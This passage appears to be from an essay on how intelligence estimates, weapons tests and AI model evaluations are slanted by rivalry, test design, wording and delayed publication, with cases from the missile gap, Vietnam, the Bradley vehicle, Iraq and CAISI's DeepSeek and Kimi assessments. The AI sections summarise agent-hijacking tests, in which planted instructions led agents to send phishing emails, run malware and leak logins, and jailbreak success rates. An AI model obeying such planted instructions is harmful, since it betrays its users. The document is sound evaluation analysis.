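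This last fact is good evidence for honest error. *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA's introduction to the declassified documents, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Stoertz blamed thin evidence, Soviet secrecy and the shock of the satellites. Analysts knew from the test flights that the missile worked, but they did not know that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of that cumbersome model and wait for a better one. A CIA account of a CIA mistake deserves some suspicion, but the agency's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, had admitted at the time that the evidence was weak. In a draft briefing of February 1961, which the CIA kept with Stoertz's paper, Kent called the evidence on production and deployment fragmentary and equivocal. He wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious for that.

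Rivalry did bring out one valuable argument. In the spring of 1960 an interagency working group chaired by an Army officer searched for launch sites and found only one that was operational, the test range at Tyuratam. The Army and Navy cut their figure for mid-1961 from about 140 in the previous estimate to 50 by August. In a footnote to the August estimate, the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were overestimating because they dismissed the lack of evidence as insufficient. He was right, but they could reasonably reply that the U-2 spy plane could photograph only a small part of a vast country, so a site that nobody had seen might still exist.

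Rivalry also made a correct revision look suspicious. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, brought a lower estimate to the Senate in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson opened the hearing by asking why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. Senators had heard so many competing numbers that a smaller one seemed politically motivated. They treated Dulles so roughly that he ordered more work on the problem, although the head of the CIA's missile branch had told him that doubling or tripling the staff of analysts would probably not speed up progress much.

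New information ended most of the dispute. Photographs and other secret sources led the agencies to identify three ICBM complexes under construction in the summer of 1961. In September they cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, State Department, 1961). For mid-1963 they forecast 75 to 125, a range that included the true figure. The Air Force still dissented. It estimated about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and 250 for mid-1963, and gave the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as one of its reasons. The Air Force seems to have been very attached to its conclusion, but a theory about Soviet aims could explain that as well as budget interests could.

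### Counting the enemy in Vietnam, 1967

The evidence of motive is much stronger in a dispute from the Vietnam War. General William Westmoreland's military command in Saigon was responsible for counting the enemy, and the CIA mostly left the job to it. Some CIA analysts informally checked the command's figures and thought they were much too low, but the agency did no organised work on the question until April 1967, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked it for independent assessments. Harold Ford, who had worked on Vietnam for the agency, describes the dispute in the CIA's official history of its dealings with the war's policymakers.

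In May 1967 the command's total was 292,000. The CIA told the State Department that the true figure was probably around 500,000, and Sam Adams, its most determined analyst on the subject, estimated 600,000. Most of the gap came from irregular forces, such as guerrillas and village militias. The command had counted 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars for years, while the CIA's estimators saw documentary evidence for 250,000 to 300,000.

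Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted a single estimate from all the intelligence agencies, so the two sides had to agree on a number. He sent his assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon in September. Carver reported that the command was stonewalling "obviously under orders", and that Westmoreland had in effect forbidden any total above 300,000. A few days later he accepted a total of 249,000, with the enemy's political organisers counted separately and no figure for most of the part-time forces.

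Ford found no clear record of why Carver gave way. Several participants recalled a cable in which Helms ordered him to settle, but Carver said he had received no such order, and Helms did not remember sending one. Carver's own team was also divided. The biographer Thomas Powers offered another explanation, that Helms was already in a fierce argument with the military over whether bombing North Vietnam worked and did not want a second one. If Powers was right, the CIA gave up its estimate partly to save its strength for the bombing dispute. The simple models of rivalry leave this out because they include only one dispute between agencies.

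The finished estimate of November 1967 put enemy forces at no more than 208,000, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 in the agencies' estimate of the previous year. The drafters had changed what they counted, but a reader who compared the two estimates would have seen an army shrinking by almost a third. The low figures were at the front, and the drafters acknowledged further on that the enemy's total strength was considerably greater. The compromise also put the CIA's name to the command's claim, which a report from the command alone could not have done. Readers could easily have mistaken the agreement of two rivals for independent confirmation.

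Several officials left evidence of why they wanted a low number. Robert Komer, who ran the pacification programme in Saigon, opposed counting the irregulars because it would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000". General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned that the command had been presenting an image of success and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. According to the CIA analyst George Allen, Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who headed the command's own counting section, told him that he too believed the total was 500,000 but that "this is a command position". Allen also recalled that Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the ceiling in the negotiations, admitted years later that he had never believed in it.

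The command's side also had honest arguments. Its officers said that the irregulars were hard to define and count, and that they added little to the enemy's fighting power. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, defended the compromise and called the evidence for the higher figure "spongy". Carver continued to think that the agreed number was about right. He took the enemy's failure to follow up its attacks across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive of early 1968 as a sign that it lacked the larger force. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that the argument returned in 1975, when Adams, writing in *Harper's*, accused the command of deliberate undercounting, and that the 1984–85 trial of Westmoreland's libel suit against the broadcaster CBS brought out a huge amount of new information. Both Hawkins and the command's former intelligence chief testified at the trial that the ceiling had been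 political.

Ford attributes the surprise at Tet less to the low estimate than to the optimism of senior officials, who tended to discount reports that didn't fit it. Even CIA headquarters played down a warning from its Saigon station in December 1967.

### Team B, 1976

Graham, by then a retired general, joined an exercise in 1976 that was meant to create rivalry. Critics thought the CIA was now underestimating the Soviet Union, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for a competing analysis. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to let panels of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts. One panel studied Soviet air defences and another studied missile accuracy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, which examined Soviet aims and is what people usually mean by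 "Team B".

Pipes and his colleagues on Team B argued that CIA analysts had tacitly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. They believed the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to win such a war. It was fair to question the assumption, and the CIA's analysts had to defend a judgement they might otherwise have left unstated. But Team B did badly on some hardware. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have around 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that.

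The exercise did not meet the conditions under which advocates help. One team had to argue that the CIA was too complacent, but no team had to argue that it was too alarmed. Suppose the CIA's honest estimate for some weapon is 100 and an advocate argues for 200. A reader who splits the difference will believe 150, even if the CIA was right. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the narrow range of opinion on the Pipes panel in 1978, after parts of the secret argument had reached the newspapers.

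Team B's members did not run a missile force, so they had no missile budget to protect. But several were already known for hard-line views, and Pipes and another member, Paul Nitze, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending. That is evidence of how the organisers chose the panel, but it doesn't prove that anyone wrote something they didn't believe. Pipes defended the exercise for years afterwards and seems to have believed what he wrote. If so, the distortion came mainly from the choice of members.

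### When rivalry helped

People write histories of disputes that went badly, so famous cases probably make rivalry look worse than it is. The most useful comparison is with the CIA's other disagreement with the military in 1967, over the bombing of North Vietnam. The CIA did much better in this one, where it didn't have to agree on a text with the military. It sent its assessments to McNamara and the White House under its own name, and concluded that the bombing was not seriously limiting the enemy's operations in the South. Ford credits these reports with helping to change McNamara's mind about the war. Carver, who was judging his own agency's work, thought in 1970 that they were probably the CIA's most important contribution to Johnson's decision to cut back the bombing in March 1968.

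Separate data would have helped most with the missile gap. The agencies shared all their evidence, and CIA officials later described this as a strength of the estimates. Sharing let the Army and the Air Force argue about the same facts, but it also left everyone with the same blind spot, as happened again in the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002. Two bodies that test the same AI model are in a similar position if the developer gives both of them the same version with its safeguards on. Each could run its own tests and write down a judgement before they exchange results. They could then check each other's work without one team starting from the other's mistake.

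The CIA's work on Vietnam was possible because its analysts did not work for Westmoreland. Hawkins did, so he could not report 500,000, but for several months the CIA's analysts could show the higher figure to officials in Washington. That protection weakened when Helms ordered everybody to agree. A testing unit and an intelligence agency effectively have the same superior if one White House office can stop both their reports, even if they look independent on an organisation chart.

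Even giving agencies separate data and separate superiors does little good if the reader sees only one answer. Readers of the 1960 missile estimate could see that the agencies' forecasts for 1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers, and a careful reader would have concluded that nobody really knew. The 1967 estimate gave only one low total. That September Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, asked the CIA for a list of only the good news from Vietnam. According to Allen, Helms sent the list with a covering note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war, and Rostow removed the note before giving the list to Johnson.

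## How findings are shaped by the choice of tests, comparisons and wording

Rostow misled the president by removing the note that explained how to read the CIA's list, without changing a word of the list itself. A test report can mislead in a similar way even when every number in it is accurate. The testers may have set up the test so that the worst outcome could not happen, compared the result with the wrong thing, or left the summary to someone who wanted to promote a particular view.

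### Where to aim

The US Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, introduced in the early 1980s, carries infantry into battle along with a large store of fuel and ammunition. Critics feared that one hit on the ammunition could kill everyone inside. In the mid-1980s the Army fired antitank weapons at Bradleys to find out how vulnerable they were. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who monitored this work for the Pentagon, thought the Army had made the tests too easy.

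Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that Burton told Congress the Army picked the exact spots it wanted to hit and used weapons guided by rails to hit them. He accepted these shots but wanted the Army to fire under simulated combat conditions as well. According to *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, congressional auditors reported that the Army had avoided shots that could have gone straight into the stored ammunition. Even if a quarter of random hits would set off the ammunition, a tester who never shoots at it will record no explosions, however many rounds he fires.

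An Army spokesman replied that the Army already knew a Bradley would blow up if people fired at it randomly. The argument has some merit, because an explosion destroys an expensive vehicle and much of the evidence, whereas a shot aimed at one part shows engineers what happens to that part. But aimed shots can't show how many vehicles and soldiers would survive a battle.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, largely agreed with Burton. *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing*, its February 1986 report, concluded that the first round of tests gave no realistic picture of the Bradley's vulnerability or of likely casualties. The Army had gathered too little information and set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The Army's report also left out expected casualties and catastrophic losses. The official who monitored the tests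 had written that most antitank weapons did considerable damage.

The Army began a second round of tests in March 1986 but suspended it during a dispute with the Defense Department, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). Production continued in the meantime. By the end of 1988, when the auditors expected the tests to finish, the Army would have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986).

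In late 1986 Congress passed a live-fire law that barred the Pentagon from putting major combat systems into full production before they had gone through realistic survivability tests. The law defined a realistic test as loading a vehicle with the fuel and explosives it would normally carry in combat, then firing at it with the munitions an enemy would probably use. The Defense Secretary could waive the requirement but had to explain the waiver to Congress.

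The definition ruled out testing only an empty vehicle, but it left the Army many other choices. GAO complained in *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) that the Army planned to fire too few rounds from some likely weapons for a statistically significant result. If a weapon destroys a Bradley in one hit out of five, five test shots will produce no losses about a third of the time, and the Army could then truthfully report that the vehicle had survived every hit. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) reports that the Army had by then added armour, lined the turret to protect the crew from debris, and changed how the vehicle stored fuel and ammunition. The live-fire tests were probably not the only reason for these changes, but the change to ammunition storage addressed the weakness that the early shots had avoided.

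### Where to run the model

AI testers have similar choices, and CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, shows how much depends on them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, had set the subject by directing CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists CAISI's other tasks under the plan: assessing what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely people use foreign AI, how the international competition stands, and whether rivals' systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence. The plan also called for checks on how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

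CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The most alarming results came from two security tests. The first covered agent hijacking, which CAISI defines as planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent may read while working, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The second test used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

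CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Customers reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 through online services, where the developer can add filters. The 94% and 8% figures may therefore compare an unfiltered model with filtered ones. That comparison is reasonable for a business choosing between the products, because it would use them in those forms. It is a poorer guide to how carefully each company trained its model, and it is of little use for judging DeepSeek's own app.

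Where testers access a model can also affect its political answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek's R1 deviated clearly from a set of mostly Western models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Results can also vary between versions from the same company. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) recorded successful jailbreaks in 45.33% of attempts on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 9.60% on the ordinary V3.2. By choosing which version to test, a tester could make DeepSeek look careless or fairly cautious without falsifying anything.

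### Which opponent to pick

NIST's release reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. But CAISI tested four American models, and they were not equally good. CAISI published the following scores, in percentages of tasks solved, with its December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
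|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
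| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beats DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight. Opus 4 beats it on five, and gpt-oss on only two. GPT-5 is the right opponent if the question is which country has the most capable model. But a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers can't download GPT-5. It would have to compare V3.1 with gpt-oss, which is also free to download, and there the Chinese model mostly wins. (gpt-oss is much smaller, so it is cheaper to run, and it did better on both hacking tests.)

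The cost comparison depended even more on which model DeepSeek was compared with. NIST claimed in a release heading that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models", but its evidence there covered only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's cheaper model. The release didn't mention that the comparison had limits or that the findings were preliminary, both of which were stated in the technical report, according to *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* from Daily Security Review, a trade site and not a strong source.

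Ratios such as "12 times" also leave out the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 1.2% and a rise from 5% to 60% are both twelvefold, but only the second would frighten most buyers. Ticong quotes the technical report's hijacking rates, which are 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models. Their ratio is about nine rather than 12, so they may cover only some of the attacks, but they show that the problem was serious.

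Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed, called CAISI's whole evaluation of DeepSeek a political "hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025) complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, as well as older American ones. If open models generally have weaker safeguards, he argued, then CAISI had measured a difference between open and closed models and presented it as one between China and the United States. He also objected to private benchmarks that outsiders cannot check, and pointed out that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. He accused NIST of confusing the risk of using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with the risk of running a downloaded copy of a model, which does not.

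The point about open models seems to me the hardest to answer, though CAISI did include gpt-oss. His complaint that the cost figure came without a method is weaker, because CAISI's later evaluations refer readers to the 2025 report for its benchmarks, methods and token accounting. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) added that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2, but DeepSeek had released that model the same week, so CAISI could hardly have included it.

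Other researchers have since run similar tests with different questions and attacks, and their findings best support the political result. A 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus tested nine models on 145 sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, found that five Chinese chatbots repeated pro-Beijing falsehoods 40% of the time in English.

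These studies support CAISI's claim that Chinese models are more likely to follow the Chinese government's line, but not its figure of four times as many misleading narratives. The size of the gap depends on the questions. NewsGuard found almost no difference between results in English and Mandarin, whereas CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. *Model Audit* used another set of prompts, of which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%.

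The hijacking result is less settled. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested a different kind of attack on newer models and found that it succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.5 than against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Who writes the summary

The best-documented case of misleading wording comes from the months before the Iraq war. In September 2002, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement, on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates commonly take months, but officials finished this one in weeks because Congress was about to vote on the war. Congress received a secret estimate, and the public received an unclassified white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two, and the Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported its findings.

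The secret estimate said that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, but put it at 100 to 500 metric tons. The white paper left out this caveat and said "a few hundred". It also left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which made opinions read as facts. Officials told the committee's staff that they had cut the phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted.

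The secret estimate also judged that Iraq was developing drones, probably to deliver biological weapons. A footnote recorded that the Air Force's intelligence director, whose agency had primary responsibility for analysing drone technology, disagreed. The white paper repeated the judgement but left out the footnote, and President Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech that October. The white paper also added the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence about how Iraq might deliver biological weapons. A committee aide said that neither George Tenet, the CIA's director, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had added them.

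Some of the differences between the white paper and the estimate may have an innocent explanation. Officials started the white paper in May 2002 at the request of the National Security Council. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft from July, two months before Congress asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. Officials later merged the paper with declassified parts of the estimate, so it was never simply a summary, and a hurried merger could have caused some of the differences.

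Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, thought it significant that all the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. The deleted hedges are weak evidence of the editor's intent, since removing "we assess" makes any claim sound more certain. The missing footnote and the added threat are harder to explain as stylistic edits.

The white paper also exaggerated an estimate that was already wrong. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the main judgements in the secret text to be overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Keeping every caveat would have given readers more reason to doubt these judgements, but would not have corrected them.

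The public text misled people, but the record is less clear about who, if anyone, meant it to. The committee's staff had reviewed over 45,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people, according to the Acronym Institute, and the committee found no political pressure on analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a foreign-policy research institute, sharply criticised that conclusion. But its own earlier report, excerpted in *Intelligence Failures* (2004), had found only that the sudden shift in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Prados thinks that later documents and a second Senate report in 2008 strengthen the case for politicization.

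NIST's release on CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation put a statement by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, above the findings. Lutnick said that "the report is clear that American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's results support some of this. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench hacking tasks, while V3.1 solved 40%. But on MMLU-Pro, V3.1 came within 1.2 points of the best American score, and the word "dominates" does not appear in NIST's list of key findings. The results can't support the remark about foreign AI, because CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, which can't show whether a French or Korean model is dangerous. Lutnick was entitled to argue for buying American, but he presented the argument as something the report had made "clear", and many readers would have seen his version first.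 MeriTalk's headline, *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, credited the Secretary's phrase to CAISI.

Testers can also mislead with their own summaries. In July 2026, after the reported order to stop public assessments, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked Moonshot AI's new model to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. The summary at the top gives Kimi K3's average, step 17, and compares it with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 also completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, but this appears only much further down. The testers concluded there that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody had given it access to the network. Both results are true, but the second belonged at the top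 too, because it matters more to somebody who runs a small company's network. I doubt that anyone was hiding it, because the testers described it fully and explained how their network was easier to attack than a real one.

### What a reader can check

A report should describe its test settings fully enough for somebody else to repeat the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) discloses that the mathematics tests used a special prompt from the developer, and that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also states that the American models kept their extra filters in the security tests and ran without them in the capability tests, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either. Small differences in settings can matter even when the test has the same name. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench in this assessment and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks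 later, and readers would need both sets of settings to work out why.

A reader should also be able to see every model and every test, because the choice of tests can determine how large a gap looks. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In a rough comparison using the published scores, one of those models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, leads by 4.8 percentage points on a plain average of the nine benchmarks. The lead rises to 7.7 points if scores are first averaged within each of the five subjects, so that each subject counts equally. Leaving out the two benchmarks that CAISI described as held out from developers reduces the lead on the plain average to 1.4 points.

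CAISI uses a more sophisticated method than a plain average, estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models succeed at which tasks. But it also gives the five subjects equal weight, and V4 had only one listed benchmark in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, where it was well behind.

DeepSeek may have trained its model on tasks like the public ones, which would explain the weak scores on the held-out tests and make those tests the more accurate measure. Or the two held-out tests may happen to suit American models. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because they can't see the tasks. CAISI did say that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results, which partly answers Hartford's complaint about private tests.

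Testing bodies should report how uncertain a score is alongside the score itself. CAISI gave V4 Pro an ability score of 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749, plus or minus 46. Those ranges overlap, so a headline claiming that either model beat the other could be wrong. Opus 4.6 scored clearly higher, at 999, plus or minus 27. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three-quarters of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. Results are also less certain when a test is repeated only a few times. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing the network attack is one in ten, five attempts instead of ten would more often than not have produced no success.

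Another way to check for slant is to look for results that the sponsor would not have wanted. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a less flattering result for American companies than the one in 2025. It also reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. These findings are evidence against the idea that CAISI's testers simply wrote what the administration wanted to hear, though the 2025 release may still have been slanted.

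Finally, a reader can check who wrote the summary. The pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 and Kimi K3 open with findings in the testers' own terms and carry no statement from the Commerce Secretary. The testers' wording can still be too strong or too weak. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, though its score on CVE-Bench had risen from 36.7% to 50.5%. The same page gave the scores, so readers could use them to disagree with that description.

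## How finished findings are delayed or left unpublished

Readers who doubted CAISI's description of Kimi K2 Thinking could check it against the scores. Readers can't do this when officials never release a report, and they gain little from a report released after the decision it should have informed.

### Ways of holding a report back

One way to delay a finished report is to keep calling it a draft. In March 2014 the BBC programme *Newsnight* alleged that the British prime minister's office was blocking a civil service analysis of how immigration affects unemployment. Downing Street sources said the analysis was not yet complete. The Home Office published it two days later. The home secretary had earlier claimed that 23 British workers would be out of a job for every 100 extra immigrants, but the analysis found little evidence of such an effect when the economy was strong. *Missing Evidence*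 (Sedley, 2016) describes this and eight other cases in which the British government allegedly delayed, withheld or censored research.

Officials can also ask for another review. A study of food banks for the environment ministry came out eight months late, according to the researchers. The ministry said it was still checking the study's quality. The researchers said the first reviews had been positive, and people only later raised concerns about what the findings would mean for policy. During the delay, the welfare minister denied that benefit reforms were sending more people to food banks, a claim the study contradicted when it was published.

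Researchers and governments sometimes agree to hold findings until a policy announcement. In 2013 researchers at Sheffield University estimated that a minimum price for alcohol would eventually prevent about 625 deaths a year, and that a ban on selling it below cost would prevent about 15. They had agreed from the start to publish alongside the government's response, so the public saw the figures on the day that ministers chose the ban, too late to argue about the choice. In another case, Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, told Sedley that advisers to the prime minister held up a 200-page report on mental health because two pages on recession and depression clashed with a speech about the economy. An election can delay publication for much longer. Sedley heard that new governments may sometimes send research that their predecessors ordered straight to the National Archives.

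An agency can also limit who sees a finished report. In autumn 2015 Public Health England refused to give its review of ways to cut sugar consumption to the House of Commons health committee, which was holding an inquiry into childhood obesity. The agency said ministers needed time to consider the review. It published the review that October, after a public row.

Classifying a report as secret restricts its circulation by law, and a reader who passes it on may go to prison. A department can also limit a report's circulation, though less strictly, by choosing a convenient label for it. The environment ministry treated a study of shale gas drilling's possible effects on the countryside as an internal report, so it did not publish the study as research. The health ministry's definition of research covered only studies that met internationally recognised standards, which excluded work by consultants.

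### Why delay is hard to prove

To prove that officials delayed a report, an outsider has to show when it was finished and why it wasn't published then. The finishing date is often a matter of opinion, because another round of checking can always be useful. There may also be no single person to blame. If five offices read a report one after another and each takes three weeks, it comes out 15 weeks later, although no office held it for long.

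Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, tried to measure the problem for the charity Sense about Science, of which he was a trustee. He and two of its staff took written evidence and interviewed researchers, officials and politicians. They also sent freedom-of-information requests to 24 government departments and two agencies, asking for every study commissioned between July 2013 and July 2015 and how many remained unpublished.

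Only four departments and the two agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments by Sedley's count (nine in his own table) replied that finding the information would cost too much. The energy ministry and the Foreign Office had no central record of what they had commissioned. The defence ministry's research laboratory said a search could take up to 160 working days. Sedley had set out to count late reports, but much of the government could not say how many reports it had, although it was spending about £2.5 billion a year on research to guide policy.

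Sedley therefore relied on the nine cases, most of which had come to light through the press. He found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research", but journalists can't report on a study that nobody outside the department has heard of. The cases also can't show how common delay is, because the press had no reason to write about studies that came out on time. Sedley thought departments probably published most external research without undue delay. He did not examine research that civil servants do themselves, which is closer to what a government testing body produces.

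Readers of Sedley's report drew different conclusions. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, took it as confirmation that departments are slapdash. Hansard's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017) records Lord Young's reply for the government in the House of Lords that the problem was delay, not suppression. He also pointed out that departments could already publish everything on the government's website, according to Hansard's *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017). Sedley's team had asked officials and researchers about that website, but none of them praised it, and one recommended using Google instead to find out what the government was doing.

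Disorganization and political motives can both contribute to a delay. When a department keeps no list of its studies, someone can easily hold one back, and an innocent delay also looks suspicious. Complete records would let outsiders compare publication times across many reports. They might find, for example, that a department usually publishes welcome results after three months and awkward ones after nine. Awkward results may deserve more checking, but the department would have to explain the pattern, which is harder than explaining one late report.

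### The reactor study of 1965

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the 1970s, published WASH-740, a report on the worst credible reactor accident. In the worst case, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated, it would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and destroy property worth $7 billion. The report became a favourite of opponents of nuclear power, and Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called it an "albatross around our necks".

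In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update of WASH-740. American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says refuting WASH-740 had become a priority by then and calls the request a major mistake. Companies were now building larger reactors, which contain more radioactive material, so Brookhaven's new estimates were worse. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists them as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

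The AEC hoped to put these numbers in context by showing that such an accident was very unlikely. Its contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. A country with 1,000 reactors would accumulate 500 years of operation every six months, so the estimate allowed for up to two major accidents a year there.

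The AEC did not publish the update. WISE International claims that the AEC covered up the results for eight years because it feared more public opposition to new reactors, and that a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, forced their release in 1973. WISE campaigns against nuclear power, and its account is imprecise in places. For example, it describes the property damage as "many times worse" than in 1957, but the published figures imply about two and a half times. The American Nuclear Society, whose members mostly work in the field, agrees that the results were bad and that the AEC badly wanted better ones. That makes WISE's explanation plausible. A letter or minute in which an official gave fear of opposition as the reason would be much stronger evidence of motive than either account.

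Officials did have a legitimate reason to dislike the numbers. The deaths were estimated for a worst case, with no sound estimate of how likely it was, and the contractor had very little operating experience to work from. A short record can't show that accidents are rare, however safe the reactors are. As a rule of thumb, N years of operation without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3 in N per year. Even perfect reactors would therefore need a combined 1,500 years of operation to support a limit of one in 500 per year.

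But the AEC could have printed that explanation next to the figures. It had already published a worst-case estimate without a proper probability in 1957, when the figure was smaller. While the newer figures went unpublished, American power companies ordered dozens of large reactors, and people living near the proposed sites argued about safety using the older, lower estimate.

### Mad cow disease, 1986 and 1987

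Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it late in 1986. The agriculture ministry had to promote the interests of farmers and food companies and protect the public from unsafe food. The European Environment Agency argues that the ministry failed at both because the two duties conflicted.

For about six months after the discovery of BSE, the ministry and the State Veterinary Service kept the new disease quiet. Lord Phillips, the senior judge who led the official inquiry, judged in 2000 that this embargo "should not have occurred", as The Independent reported. He found that secrecy had impeded the collection of data on how far the disease had spread. Vets who had not heard of the disease were less likely to recognise or report it, so the embargo helped to keep officials ignorant of its spread. Pearce, in *Bad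 news travelled too slowly*, reported evidence to the inquiry that experts had learned of BSE informally.

Limited circulation continued after the embargo ended. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson told the inquiry that the government's veterinary laboratory refused several times between 1989 and 1991 to let his team use its database on the epidemic, according to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*. The government was relying on a ban on feeding meat and bonemeal to cattle, and Anderson said the data would have shown him that the ban was not fully effective and that new infections were still happening. He was speaking with hindsight and about his own skills, but his claim can be checked against the database.

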